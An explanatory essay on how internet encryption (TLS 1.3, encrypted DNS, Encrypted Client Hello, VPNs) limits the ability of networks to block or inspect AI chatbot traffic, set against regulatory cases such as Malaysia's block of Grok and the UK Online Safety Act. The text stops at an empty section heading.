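# Can network inspection govern AI as internet encryption spreads?

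## What a network can see of an encrypted AI session

Governments, employers and schools have tried to enforce rules on artificial intelligence from inside the network, by blocking chatbots or inspecting the traffic that reaches them. The spread of internet encryption may limit how much of this they can still do. In January 2026 Malaysia's communications regulator blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because it said the companies behind Grok had done too little to stop it producing unlawful sexual content, as The Star reported in *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026).

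The regulator had first asked the companies for safeguards. According to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026), the communications minister told Parliament that when their answers did not satisfy the regulator, the government directed Malaysia's internet providers to enforce a restriction. To comply with such an order, a provider has to pick the forbidden traffic out of everything else its customers send. In *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, Hall, Aaron and colleagues call this step identification and distinguish it from interference, which is dropping or spoiling the connection.

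Eric Rescorla, the engineer who wrote the current standard for web encryption, points out in Educated Guesswork's *Network-based Web blocking techniques (and evading them)* that anyone can disconnect a network from the internet, but that makes the network useless. He writes that operators want to stop some traffic and let the rest through. They do this with a middlebox, a filter or firewall inside a network that examines or alters traffic between two other parties. A middlebox can sort traffic only by what it can read, so the first question is what it can read when a person uses a chatbot.

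### One prompt, from laptop to chatbot

Suppose someone in a café types a question into a chatbot's website. The question first crosses the local network, which here is the café's Wi-Fi but could also be an office or school network. It then passes to the internet provider, the company that connects the café to the rest of the internet. Many sites also place a content delivery network in front of their own servers. This is a company, such as Cloudflare, that serves many unrelated sites from shared addresses and answers from machines close to the user. The question finally reaches the AI provider, which runs the model.

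Some years ago, sites normally used version 1.2 of TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web traffic between a device and a server, without any other protection.

The laptop has the chatbot's name, but networks deliver data to numerical addresses. The laptop looks up the address by querying a DNS server, part of the internet's directory system. Usually the café's network tells the laptop which DNS server to use, and the query travels unencrypted, so the café and the internet provider can both read the chatbot's name. Whoever runs the DNS server can also block the site by refusing to answer or by returning a false address, which is one of the oldest and cheapest blocking methods.

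Next the laptop opens a connection to the address. Encryption between the laptop and the chatbot cannot hide the destination address or the sender's address, because every network on the way has to read the first to deliver the data and the second so that the reply can be returned. How much the destination address reveals depends on who else uses it. If only the AI company uses it, an observer can identify the company from the address. If a content delivery network serves hundreds of sites from it, the observer learns which delivery network the laptop contacted and little else.

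The laptop then sends the ClientHello, the opening message of TLS. Since one address may serve many sites, the message names the site the laptop wants, so that the server can answer with the right certificate, the signed document that proves a site's identity. The laptop sends this name in a field called the Server Name Indication, or server name for short, before the two ends have agreed on any key, so everyone along the path can read it. Under TLS 1.2 the server's certificate is also unencrypted and contains the site's name. Hall and colleagues count China, Egypt, Iran, Qatar, South Korea, Turkey, Turkmenistan and the United Arab Emirates among the governments that filter by server name on a wide scale.

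From here on the two ends encrypt what they send. The café and the internet provider cannot read the question, the user's login, the page within the site or the model's answer. They can still record how much data passes, when, and between which addresses. Traffic analysis means drawing inferences from these records without decrypting anything. On Educated Guesswork, Rescorla rates it as a real threat to privacy that can distinguish broad kinds of activity, such as video and webmail, but is poor at establishing precise behaviour, such as which images a person looked at on a given site. It is also fairly expensive and requires watching a connection for some time, whereas a filter that reads the server name can act at the start.

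Unlike the café, the content delivery network can usually read both the question and the answer. In the common arrangement, the encrypted connection from the laptop ends at the delivery network's machine, which decrypts the request and forwards it to the AI provider over a separate connection. The provider can also read both, because its model must process the text. It also holds the user's account and ordinarily the address from which the request came. The answer returns by the same route, and the café can observe only its size and timing.

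### Adding the protections one at a time

TLS 1.3 is the current version of the protocol. In July 2026, the RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) formally replaced the specification of TLS 1.2 with a revised text of TLS 1.3. (An RFC, or "request for comments", is a document in the series in which internet engineers publish their standards.) For the person in the café, the main difference is that the server now encrypts its certificate. Hall and colleagues cite researchers who found an Indian internet provider, Reliance Jio, censoring connections by the names in certificates, a method that fails against TLS 1.3. But the laptop still sends the server name unencrypted, one message earlier, and filters can read that instead, so TLS 1.3 alone hides very little more from the network.

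Encrypted DNS hides the lookup. In its best-known form, DNS-over-HTTPS, the laptop sends its query inside an ordinary encrypted web connection to a DNS server chosen by the user or the browser. The Internet Engineering Task Force's standard, *DNS Queries over HTTPS (DoH)*, lists preventing devices on the path from interfering with lookups as one of its two purposes. The café and the internet provider can no longer learn the chatbot's name from the query or forge the answer. The operator of the chosen DNS server still learns the name, and that operator may be a browser maker's partner or a large technology company in another country. Because these queries look like other encrypted web traffic to an outside observer, a network operator who wants to see the lookups again has to find and block those DNS servers, which raises the same problem as blocking websites.

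Encrypted DNS alone also has a limited effect, because the server name is still sent in readable form a moment later. The two protections have to be combined with a third.

That third protection is Encrypted Client Hello, or ECH, an extension of TLS 1.3 that became a published standard in March 2026 (RFC Editor, *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, 2026). Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, describe the server name as "perhaps the most sensitive information left unencrypted in TLS 1.3". ECH protects it by sending two opening messages, one inside the other.

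The company that runs the front-end servers, typically a content delivery network, publishes an encryption key, usually through DNS, so the laptop receives the key along with the server's address. The laptop then writes two messages. The inner message contains the chatbot's real name. The outer message has innocuous values in the sensitive fields and a public name belonging to the delivery network in the server name field. The laptop encrypts the inner message with the published key, puts the result in a field of the outer message, and sends that. Observers along the path see the public name, while the delivery network decrypts the inner message, finds the chatbot's name and uses it to continue the connection.

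If the delivery network cannot decrypt the inner message, perhaps because the key is out of date, it completes the handshake under the public name. The laptop sends no question over that connection and uses it only to get a fresh key and try again. ECH is designed to prevent a network operator from making it fail in order to push the laptop back to a readable server name. A middlebox cannot forge the signal that switches ECH off unless the laptop already accepts the middlebox's certificates as genuine for the public name. Browsers and other software that have no key for a site can also send a dummy field of the same shape, so an observer can tell little from the field's presence about whether someone is really using ECH.

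ECH is mainly designed to stop anyone on the network path from telling which server in an anonymity set a user is connecting to. Rescorla and colleagues define an anonymity set as a group of servers that share a location and look and behave alike from outside. An observer can still see which company runs the front server, and that company decides how large the set is. If it publishes one key for a hundred thousand sites, an observer can't tell a visit to the chatbot from a visit to any of the others. But ECH doesn't hide which site a user visits if the company gives each site its own key, because an observer can tell the keys apart and each set then has only one member.

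An AI company that serves its chatbot from its own machines, at addresses nobody else uses, therefore gets little from ECH, which would hide the chatbot only among the company's other sites. An observer might not know whether a user was reading the help pages or talking to the model, but would know whose service it was. For a small AI service behind a big delivery network, the protection could be nearly complete. So how much a regulator can see of AI traffic depends a good deal on hosting decisions that AI companies make based on cost and speed.

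According to the standard, "ECH is not in itself sufficient to protect the identity of the server", because unencrypted DNS queries and the server's address may also reveal it. Hall and colleagues think that in most cases an observer can infer which site a person is visiting from the destination address. That would seriously limit the protection ECH offers, but it is in slight tension with their remark that blocking by address is crude and works poorly with delivery networks, which spread content over hundreds or thousands of addresses. The two claims are probably true of different sites.

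What a network can see also depends on who controls the laptop. On a managed device, one whose software an employer, school or agency controls, the administrator can turn off ECH and encrypted DNS by policy, which makes the server name readable again. The administrator can also install an interception proxy, a middlebox that decrypts, reads and re-encrypts traffic from devices configured to trust it. The café cannot do either to its customers' laptops, and ordinarily an internet provider cannot either.

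A VPN, or virtual private network, carries all of the laptop's traffic through an encrypted connection to an intermediary, which forwards it to the real destinations. The café and the internet provider can measure the traffic, but the only address they can read is the intermediary's. The DNS lookup, the chatbot's address and the server name all pass inside the encrypted connection. The VPN company can now read what the internet provider could have read without the VPN. It can read the server name if the site uses plain TLS 1.3, but only the address and the public name if the site uses ECH.

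Unlike the other protections, a VPN also changes what the AI provider learns. The request seems to come from the VPN's address, perhaps in a different country from the café, so an AI company can't rely on the address to locate the customer. Networks may block the VPN itself. Hall and colleagues describe how some censors try to recognise whole categories of protocol, including those used by circumvention tools, but note that the methods are resource-intensive, imprecise and liable to catch innocent traffic.

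For a chatbot behind a content delivery network, the arrangements compare like this:

| Protection in use | Local network (café, office, school) | Internet provider | Content delivery network | AI provider | Who else learns the site's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.2, ordinary DNS | Site name (from the lookup, server name and certificate), address, size and timing, for a particular device | The same, for the customer's line | Question, answer, user's address | Question, answer, account, usually the user's address | The DNS operator, often one of the first two |
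| TLS 1.3, ordinary DNS | Site name (from the lookup and server name), address, size and timing | The same | As above | As above | The DNS operator |
| TLS 1.3 and encrypted DNS | Site name (from the server name), address, size and timing | The same | As above | As above | The chosen DNS operator |
| TLS 1.3, encrypted DNS and ECH | The delivery network's public name, address, size and timing | The same | As above | As above | The chosen DNS operator |
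| VPN | The VPN's address, size and timing | The same | Question, answer, the VPN's address | Question, answer, account, the VPN's address | The VPN company, unless the site uses ECH and the lookup is encrypted |

The left side of the table empties from top to bottom, but the right side hardly changes, because TLS protects a conversation from people between the two ends and the AI provider is one of the ends. The one exception is in the column for delivery networks. Rescorla and colleagues also describe a "split mode", in which the delivery network decrypts only the inner opening message, learns the site's name from it, and relays the rest to the site's own server without being able to read it. If an AI provider chose this arrangement, only the provider and the user could read the conversation.

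Hall and colleagues treat internet providers, big international gateways, content delivery networks, online services and personal devices as points of control. Encryption of the server name was not yet widely used when they wrote in 2023, but they thought it might shift the pressure to censor onto content and application providers.

### An AI feature inside a larger service

The examples so far involve a chatbot with its own site. Much AI use does not happen on such a site, and the difficulty this creates for network inspection predates ECH and has little to do with it.

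DNS lookups and server names identify a site but not the pages or functions within it. Rescorla gives the example of a filter meant to block one page on a site and allow another. The filter cannot do this, because the browser's lookup contains only the site's name and TLS encrypts the rest of the web address. When web traffic was unencrypted, a middlebox could read the whole request and tell the pages apart, but it cannot do so under any version of TLS.

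Grok has its own website and app, but it is also a feature of the social network X, where users can put questions to it and tag it in posts (Michigan Public, 2026). A day after the Malaysian order, the local outlet TRP tested the service and reported that internet providers had blocked Grok's app and website, but that Grok still answered inside X (*MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk’s Grok AI (But Not Quite)*, 2026). One outlet's test on one day is thin evidence of how well the block worked overall, but the result is what one would expect from the protocols. An internet provider sees a question to Grok within X as a connection to X, and could have stopped it only by blocking X, including all the lawful posts there. That would be overblocking, which means cutting off lawful material because it shares an address or a provider with the target.

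An assistant built into office software raises the same problem. When someone highlights a paragraph in an online document and clicks a button to have it rewritten, the text goes to the software company over the same sort of connection that saves the document. The company's servers may then pass it to a model through an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to an AI model run by its provider. That second request travels from one company's servers to another's without crossing the office network, so neither the office nor its internet provider can inspect it. If the model belongs to a firm whose chatbot the office has blocked, the block has no effect on the request.

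The same holds for any website or app that calls a model from its own servers. A shop's customer service chat may run on a well-known model, but the visitor's network can detect only a connection to the shop.

A company can give its AI feature a separate server name, which lets a network that can read server names filter the feature without blocking the rest of the service. Some companies may well do so to please the administrators who buy their software. But a company can reverse this whenever it rearranges its servers. A regulator who relies on separate server names therefore already depends on the company's cooperation, and might as well ask it to switch the feature off.

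### Four things a rule may aim at

Whether this is a problem for a rule depends on what the rule covers. "Controlling AI" can mean several things, and network inspection reveals much more about some of them than others.

Some rules limit who can reach a model, as when a country bans a chatbot or a school blocks it during lessons. Network inspection can help enforce these rules because addresses, lookups and server names reveal which service a user is connecting to. The protections described above that hide names or addresses therefore make these rules harder to enforce. Even without encryption, inspection can't detect someone using a downloaded open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy and run on their own hardware, because using it sends no traffic.

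Other rules concern what people say to a model and what it produces in reply, such as bans on sexual images of real people or a company's rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot. The network provides no direct evidence of this content, except on managed devices with an interception proxy, and that was already true under TLS 1.2. In the Malaysian case, the regulator objected to what Grok produced but restricted who could reach it, so the order blocked harmless questions along with unlawful images. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that the restriction ended on 23 January, after X confirmed that it had put the required security measures in place on Grok. Those measures were applied at the service, where the images were made.

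A rule may instead depend on who the user is, as with a minimum age or a ban on serving people who are in a particular country or on a sanctions list. An internet provider knows who pays for a connection but not which member of the household is using it, and on a café's connection it can identify only the café. The AI provider has the account and the results of any checks it made when the user opened it, which may amount to an email address. It can also estimate the user's country from their IP address, unless they use a VPN. No party along the path has good evidence of the user's identity, age or location by default, so someone has to collect it.

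Finally, a rule may limit or monitor how much computing power someone uses, for example by imposing duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount. The café's traffic can't be used to measure this. A ten-word question may trigger a second of computation or an hour, and training a model need not involve any user's session. The computation happens on chips in data centres, and any traffic that reflects it runs within those buildings or between them. To measure it, an operator would have to monitor those links, but they are far from the networks that filter chatbots, and different companies own them.

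## The case for enforcing AI rules through the network

There are four main arguments for enforcing AI rules through the network, even though a middlebox normally can't read what people type to a chatbot. Internet providers are within a country's jurisdiction even when the AI company is not. Most people use a small number of AI services with well-known site names. A block that stops most people can be worthwhile even if some get past it. And the threat of a block may persuade a company to change its product.

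Encryption weakens some of these arguments more than others. A filter has to read site names or addresses to work from a list of services or to stop most of their users. But a court can give orders to an internet provider regardless of what the provider can read, and a company may give in to a threat of blocking before anyone filters its traffic.

### Whom a country can reach

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which requires online services to protect their users from illegal content. Many of those services operate from abroad. Ofcom says that neither it nor the UK courts can close down a website, but a court can order internet providers to block one. Hall and colleagues point out that governments generally can easily list the internet providers in their country and often have indisputable control over them.

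Ofcom's record with fines shows how hard it is to enforce rules without that kind of control. In a letter titled *Online Safety Act* (2026), Oliver Griffiths, Ofcom's group director for online safety, told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount. If a company has no assets in the UK, Ofcom often needs foreign police and private specialists to find people and property to pursue. Some companies have incorporated in places where public registers contain little information about them, and a foreign court may not recognise a British judgment.

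These figures come mostly from small services, though. Griffiths thinks larger firms are more likely to pay, and they are more likely to have British assets that Ofcom could seize. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in London, so a British regulator can reach them without going through the network. The jurisdiction argument is much stronger for an obscure site with an unidentifiable owner that turns photographs into fake nudes.

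The argument concerns whom the state can command, so it does not require an internet provider to read anything. But the provider must be able to carry out the command. The Internet Services Providers Association, which represents UK internet providers, told Ofcom that encrypted DNS, consumer VPNs and Apple's Private Relay (a feature that routes a user's browsing through intermediaries) had diluted its members' role as gatekeepers. It argued that an order would have to cover every service likely to play a part in giving access. Many of those services belong to foreign companies, so a regulator that follows this advice still has some of the original problem of enforcing rules against companies abroad. Apple and Google, however, have more reason to comply than an anonymous website does, because they have far more to lose in Britain.

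### A short list of names

A commercial chatbot can't easily change its address every week to escape a filter, because its customers have to be able to find it and pay for it. Piracy sites do move constantly, and British courts still order internet providers to block them. ISPreview, a news site about UK broadband, describes a High Court order that lets rights holders add new site names that meet set criteria without applying again each time. The order lasts six months, and the court can extend it. If internet providers can keep up with piracy sites, they should easily be able to block a few well-known chatbots.

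Griffiths would like the law to say clearly that Ofcom can get "dynamic orders", which would cover copies of a blocked site as they appear. The argument also gets some support from how fast governments have acted. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on successive days in January 2026, as Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*.

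Of the four arguments, this one relies most directly on reading traffic. A filter can match the names on the list only against lookups, server names and addresses, which encrypted DNS, ECH and shared hosting can hide. Even so, a chatbot that an AI company serves from its own addresses remains easy to pick out, and an app store can remove an app without looking at any traffic. The bigger weakness is probably that the list is short only for rules about well-known assistants. It grows quickly if a rule also covers small image generators, and no list of site names can pick out an AI feature inside a service that people use for other things.

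### Stopping most people

Parliament set a modest aim for the British power. Under section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a court can order steps to "impede" users' access to a service without finding that they will prevent access altogether. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, took a similar view of online safety enforcement in general when he gave evidence to MPs in October 2026. He accepted that Ofcom probably can't get "100% perfection" and said that it has to "move the dial" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

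Ofcom applied this standard to a suicide forum based abroad. Its director of enforcement, Suzanne Cater, said its action had resulted in "blocking this site for the vast majority of users in the UK", Greenberg reported for the technology news site Digit. The forum itself, rather than internet providers, blocked British visitors, and Ofcom had earlier become concerned that the forum's block was ineffective or not consistently maintained. The case shows that a regulator will accept a block that stops most people, but it doesn't show that a network filter can provide one.

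A block that stops most people may be enough, depending on whom the rule is meant to stop. If a government wants to keep teenagers from idly making fake nude pictures of their classmates, a block that a determined user can evade in a few minutes might still prevent most of the harm, because many teenagers would presumably give up at the first obstacle. The same block would be less useful for stopping a few criminals from using a model for fraud, because they would probably take the trouble to evade it.

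The deterrence argument also assumes that evading a block takes some effort. The Internet Services Providers Association pointed out that users don't have to do anything to get Private Relay or the encrypted DNS that browsers switch on for them, and have to do very little to get a VPN. Someone who has never heard of the block may therefore get past it. In that case, the share of people it stops depends less on how determined they are than on the default settings that browser and phone makers choose. The association has an interest here, since its members would bear the cost of blocking, but the point follows from how the protocols work. Like the argument from a short list, the deterrence argument therefore works only if networks can read the names or addresses of most ordinary users' connections.

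### The threat of a block

Malaysia's regulator used its block of Grok as leverage. It called the restriction "preventive and proportionate" and said Grok would stay blocked until effective safeguards were in place, Ng and Tarigan reported. It lifted the restriction once X said it had complied. The same month in Britain, technology secretary Liz Kendall told Parliament that X could face a fine of up to 10% of its qualifying global revenue and a court order blocking the site, but that it could "choose to act sooner".

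Kendall's threat covered all of X, not only Grok. Internet providers can't block Grok's answers inside X without blocking the rest of the site. This makes the filter imprecise, but it may give the government more leverage in a negotiation, because the company stands to lose much more. A block would also cut off everyone who uses X lawfully, which makes it harder for a government to carry out the threat.

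The suicide forum is the clearest example of a service restricting itself under pressure. Ofcom credits its enforcement action for the forum's decision to block people in the UK. But that decision also left Ofcom with no basis for asking a court to make internet providers block the site, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits*.

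Griffiths suggested several changes to the law that would make the threat last longer. At present Ofcom can begin the process only while a service is in breach. He proposed letting it seek an order against a service that has withdrawn from the UK but could easily return, and against one that has merely failed to pay a fine. Interim orders now require evidence that a service is likely to be failing in its duties, in practice nearly as much as a full order requires. He would require only grounds to suspect a breach when the case is urgent and there is a risk of serious harm. He expects the power to block a service over an unpaid fine to also discourage other companies from breaking the rules.

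It is hard to tell how much of a company's response comes from the threat of a block. X faced an investigation, a possible fine, a planned criminal offence for supplying "nudification" tools and bad publicity in several countries at about the same time. Cheshire told MPs that X "has changed", but he credited Ofcom's work as a whole. The threat also works only on companies that want a country's users. A company that earns little there can leave, which may satisfy a rule about access but does not make the product safer elsewhere.

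A government can threaten to block an AI service without reading any traffic, and if the company gives way, no traffic needs to be read. But a company has less reason to make concessions if it expects most of its users to get past the filter. Governments can partly make up for this by threatening the company's income or its apps. In the UK, for example, a court can make a service restriction order, which requires businesses such as payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with a service, whether or not its traffic is encrypted.

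### Who can order a block, and who must carry it out

Under section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can apply to a court for an access restriction order. Ofcom has to show that a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm to people in the UK, or probably would fail. The court must also find the access restriction order proportionate to the risk and consider the rights of the service, its users and whoever would have to do the blocking.

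That duty can fall on anyone who runs an "access facility", meaning any service, infrastructure or apparatus through which people reach the site and which its operator could alter to impede access. Parliament gave internet access services and app stores as examples and included operators outside the UK. It did not prescribe a filtering technique, and the court specifies the steps. These must leave access to other internet services unaffected "so far as that is possible", which seems to allow some overblocking.

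A court can make such an order only about a "regulated service". Chatbots that search the internet or let users share content already count as regulated services under the Act, but standalone chatbots that do neither currently do not. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over images made with Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. In December 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a consultation on closing this gap, which it announced in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

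Ministers already have the power to make the change under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and are asking how to use it, not whether to, according to the Reuters report *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. AI providers would have to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content and act to lower that risk, or they could be fined £18 million, or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue if that is more. If the regulations make these chatbots fully regulated services, courts could also issue access restriction orders against them. DCMS is also asking about image, video and audio generators and about tools that act on a user's behalf, so Ofcom might one day be able to ask a court to block a long list of services.

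The European Union's power comes from product safety law. Under Regulation 2019/1020, national market surveillance authorities check whether goods on sale comply with EU rules. Article 14 applies when a product poses a serious risk that the authority has no other effective way to eliminate. The authority can first demand that someone take down content about the product from an "online interface", such as a website or app, or display a warning there. If that fails, it can require providers of online services, including internet access providers, to restrict access to the interface. The regulation does not specify how they must do this. Each member state decides whether the authority acts on its own, through another public body or through a court.

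The AI Act applies Regulation 2019/1020, including its power to restrict online interfaces, to the AI systems the Act covers. Where one company has built both a chatbot and the general-purpose model underneath it, the Act gives the European Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority. The lawmakers who wrote Article 14 of the regulation were mainly thinking of shops that sell dangerous goods online. A chatbot's website is both the shop and the product, so restricting the interface cuts off the product.

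In Russia, internet providers must block the sites on a register kept by the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor. For some kinds of material, the prosecutor general's office can demand a block without going to court. Russian law controls how providers block sites more tightly than British or EU law does. Since 2019 providers have had to install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor supplies and can control centrally, so they have little say in how a block works.

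China's Cybersecurity Law requires the authorities to ensure that prohibited information from abroad is blocked using "technical measures and other necessary measures". The country's 2023 rules on generative AI contain a similar provision for foreign AI services that break Chinese law. The national internet regulator notifies the relevant organisations, which must act. Neither text specifies which technical measures to use.

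Encryption does not remove any of these powers. In Britain and the EU, people who receive an order must still carry it out, but encryption gives them fewer ways to do so. The Internet Services Providers Association asked Ofcom what blocking technology it had in mind and whether it would set a minimum standard of effectiveness.

### What operators lost to encryption

Network operators had been raising this problem for years. The fullest statement of their view is *Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators*, an RFC from July 2018 edited by Kathleen Moriarty of Dell EMC and Al Morton of AT&T Labs (Moriarty and Morton, 2018). They describe how operators relied on readable traffic to run and protect their networks. Engineers used this traffic to spot attacks and find the causes of customers' faults. Operators also needed it to meet legal duties such as court-ordered filtering, and Moriarty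 and Morton note that such rules assume the operator has access to the traffic.

One common filter they describe worked in two steps. The operator's equipment watched for lookups of site names on a blocklist and sent requests for those sites to a proxy. The proxy compared the full web address with the list and returned an error only for banned pages, leaving the rest of the site available. Encrypted DNS hides the lookups, and TLS hides the full address from the proxy. An operator still under orders to block the page may have to block the whole site, so encryption can lead to more overblocking in this respect. Parental controls have the same problem on sites that mix ordinary and adult material.

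Encryption also makes it harder to tell people why a page won't load. Mobile carriers used to redirect blocked requests to a page of explanation. Moriarty and Morton write that carriers can't do this with encrypted requests, so some simply block them, and customers may have to call to find out why. This matters for British blocking orders because section 146 lets Ofcom require those who carry out a block to notify the people affected, where possible.

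The main reply to the operators is that the same visibility also served surveillance. An operator that can recognise a visit to a banned chatbot can also log every other site its customers visit, and customers cannot check whether it does. Moriarty and Morton largely concede this, acknowledging that unencrypted traffic allowed mass monitoring by unseen parties. They also describe internet providers that interfered with the encryption of email, and others that inserted tracking identifiers into customers' web traffic for advertisers. In their view, governments that favour unencrypted access to data ignore people's need to protect their identities and finances.

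Moriarty and Morton's document is informational and carries no statement of IETF consensus, so it is best read as a record of operators' concerns rather than the view of the engineers who write internet standards. Its editors want new methods that achieve the same goals as the old visibility without exposing what users send, including methods that work on the device or the server. They do not ask for the old visibility back, but they warn that operators who lose it may be tempted into bad security practices to recover it. They say the difficulty for parental controls is that internet providers have no efficient way to manage their customers' devices.

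## The case for enforcing AI rules at the ends of the connection

Moriarty and Morton hoped that new methods on the device or the server could replace what operators used to learn from readable traffic. Many engineers who design internet protocols go further, and think the network is usually the wrong place to control what people do online. They would rather act at the ends of the connection, on the user's device or the service's own machines. Researchers who study AI regulation have reached a similar view, though their reason is that AI companies and data centre operators already have much of the information that a network filter lacks.

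### Why engineers distrust the middle

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) settled its position on surveillance in 2014, the year after Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Farrell and Tschofenig (2014), in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, define pervasive monitoring as widespread and often covert surveillance that gathers the content of communications or data about them, such as message headers. Unlike older wiretapping, it is indiscriminate and very large-scale. Farrell and Tschofenig call it an attack in a technical sense, because it subverts the intent of the people communicating, without their agreement.

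"Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack" (RFC 7258) uses the word "attack" without implying anything about motive. Criminals, advertisers and governments all monitor traffic with the same techniques, so a protocol can't keep out the worst observers and admit the well-meaning ones. Unlike Moriarty and Morton's document, RFC 7258 records the consensus of the IETF. Anyone who writes an IETF standard must be able to explain how they took pervasive monitoring into account. A government that wants a readable field for its AI filters should not expect the IETF to leave one.

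It is less clear that an AI filter is itself pervasive monitoring. A filter that reads the server name in every customer's connection to catch the few that lead to a banned chatbot is indiscriminate, but if it keeps no record of the others, "surveillance" seems a strong word for it. Farrell and Tschofenig also accept that some large-scale monitoring is useful, such as for managing networks and catching spam, and they call making networks unmanageable "not an acceptable outcome". They leave legal and political questions to others. Their document explains why filters can read less and less, but it doesn't show that a country would be wrong to block a chatbot.

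Nottingham wrote *The Internet is for End Users* for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that looks after the internet's overall technical design. The board thinks the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of others, such as network operators or governments. Nottingham adds that engineers have to design for the worst environment in which people will use a protocol, because a user who can be harmed probably will be, somewhere. A feature that helped a British internet provider carry out a court order would also help Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor.

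But Nottingham's "end users" include more than the person using the device. He counts a child's parents, and he says that a person in a photograph may have an interest in the systems that process it. By that definition, if someone uploads a woman's picture to make a fake nude, she is an end user too, and her interests conflict with the uploader's. Nottingham advises minimising harm when users' interests conflict, but that doesn't settle whether a regulator should block the image generator.

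### Three places to block

*Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), also written for the Internet Architecture Board, compares blocking in the network, at the ends of the connection, and in services such as DNS that help the two ends find each other. It assesses each by whom the blocking affects, how narrowly it hits its target, how easily people can avoid it, and what it does to security.

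Network blocking does badly on most of these. An operator may carry only half of a conversation, because replies often take a different route from requests. Filters narrow enough to avoid overblocking tend to be more complicated and may be easier to evade. To read encrypted traffic, the operator has to pose as one of the ends, and an attacker who takes over its equipment can then read the traffic of everyone behind it. Network blocking is attractive mainly because neither end has to cooperate. Barnes and colleagues think this also undermines it, because people who never agreed to a block have a reason to get round it, and the tools for doing so improve the longer it lasts.

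Blocking a site through the shared systems that direct internet traffic can affect users in other countries. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing false routes to it. The routes leaked abroad and made YouTube unreachable around the world for about two hours. The US government was able to seize domain names belonging to RojaDirecta, a Spanish website, because some of the servers that handled the names were in the United States.

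Software at either end of a connection can see the whole exchange, so it can refuse one request and allow the next. It can keep working when a service moves to a new address, and it doesn't need to break encryption. Barnes and colleagues conclude that the best way to block a service is "to disable the service at the server endpoint".

Enforcement at the endpoints, however, depends on users and companies cooperating. Users can switch off blocking software or pick up another device, and a company can ignore a foreign regulator. Barnes and colleagues note that governments sometimes block elsewhere because services refuse their requests, which is roughly how Malaysia came to block Grok. They describe every option as at best "least bad", and suggest a mixture in which a device accepts some filtering and the network gives it wider access in return.

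Acting at the server can also affect too many people. An internet provider's block normally affects only its own customers, but an application provider can change its service for users everywhere. If X had altered Grok worldwide to satisfy Malaysia, users in countries without such a rule would also have been restricted. A company can limit a change to one country, but it can't always tell which users are there.

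### The selectivity argument

Rescorla makes the engineers' case most sharply on Educated Guesswork. He was writing about a proposed EU law that would make internet providers block a list of specific web addresses containing child sexual abuse material. He leaves aside whether such blocking is legitimate and asks whether it is possible. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A network can block some traffic and let the rest through only if it can tell the two apart.
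2. Encryption hides the information that the network uses to tell them apart.
3. So, unless one of the ends helps, the network must block too much or block nothing.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, but it leaves out a question of degree, because a filter can guess. Barnes and colleagues mention systems that combine addresses, packet sizes and timing to narrow down what they block. When the target is rare, even a filter that sounds accurate can block more lawful traffic than unlawful traffic. In an invented example, one connection in a hundred goes to a banned chatbot, and a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 connections, it would block 90 to the chatbot and 99 that had nothing to do with it.

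A network can also allow only the sites it recognises and block everything else. It still has to identify the sites it permits, but not the ones it blocks. This might suit a primary school whose pupils need a few hundred sites, but a country that tried it would lose access to most of the internet.

Premise 2 is the weak one. Hall and colleagues' survey for the IRTF (the Internet Research Task Force, a sister body of the IETF) divides the entries on blocklists into keywords, domain names, protocols and addresses. Encryption can hide the first two but not the address, and Rescorla himself says that networks will still be able to block big sites that have their own addresses, such as Facebook and Google. He expects blocking to be harder when many sites share a host. Rescorla and colleagues note that the server name is the main explicit clue to a site's identity on shared hosts, so by encrypting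 it, ECH removes the most useful evidence where networks already had the least.

Someone other than the user may also control the device. An employer can install monitoring software that reads text before the browser encrypts it, and Rescorla thinks it is safest to assume that whoever operates such software controls the whole computer. He doubts that the EU would require such software on personal devices. Kazakhstan once tried to make its citizens' devices trust a certificate that would have allowed interception, but browser makers blocked the certificate.

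Even where both premises hold, the conclusion omits the pressure a government can put on hosting companies by blocking them. Barnes and colleagues observe that companies hosting a lot of material have an incentive to keep their lawful customers from being blocked. A government prepared to block a whole delivery network for a few days might therefore get it to drop one image generator, though many lawful sites would be blocked in the meantime. But this would work only because the delivery network gave in, which is consistent with Rescorla's broader claim that fine-grained blocking needs the "cooperation or coercion" of one of the endpoints.

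The argument's strength depends on what a rule is meant to stop. It applies almost fully to what people say to a chatbot and to AI features inside larger services, and increasingly to small AI sites behind big delivery networks. It mostly fails for a famous chatbot with its own addresses, at least for users without a VPN, and this is where the argument from a short list of names is strongest.

### Putting the duty on AI companies and data centres

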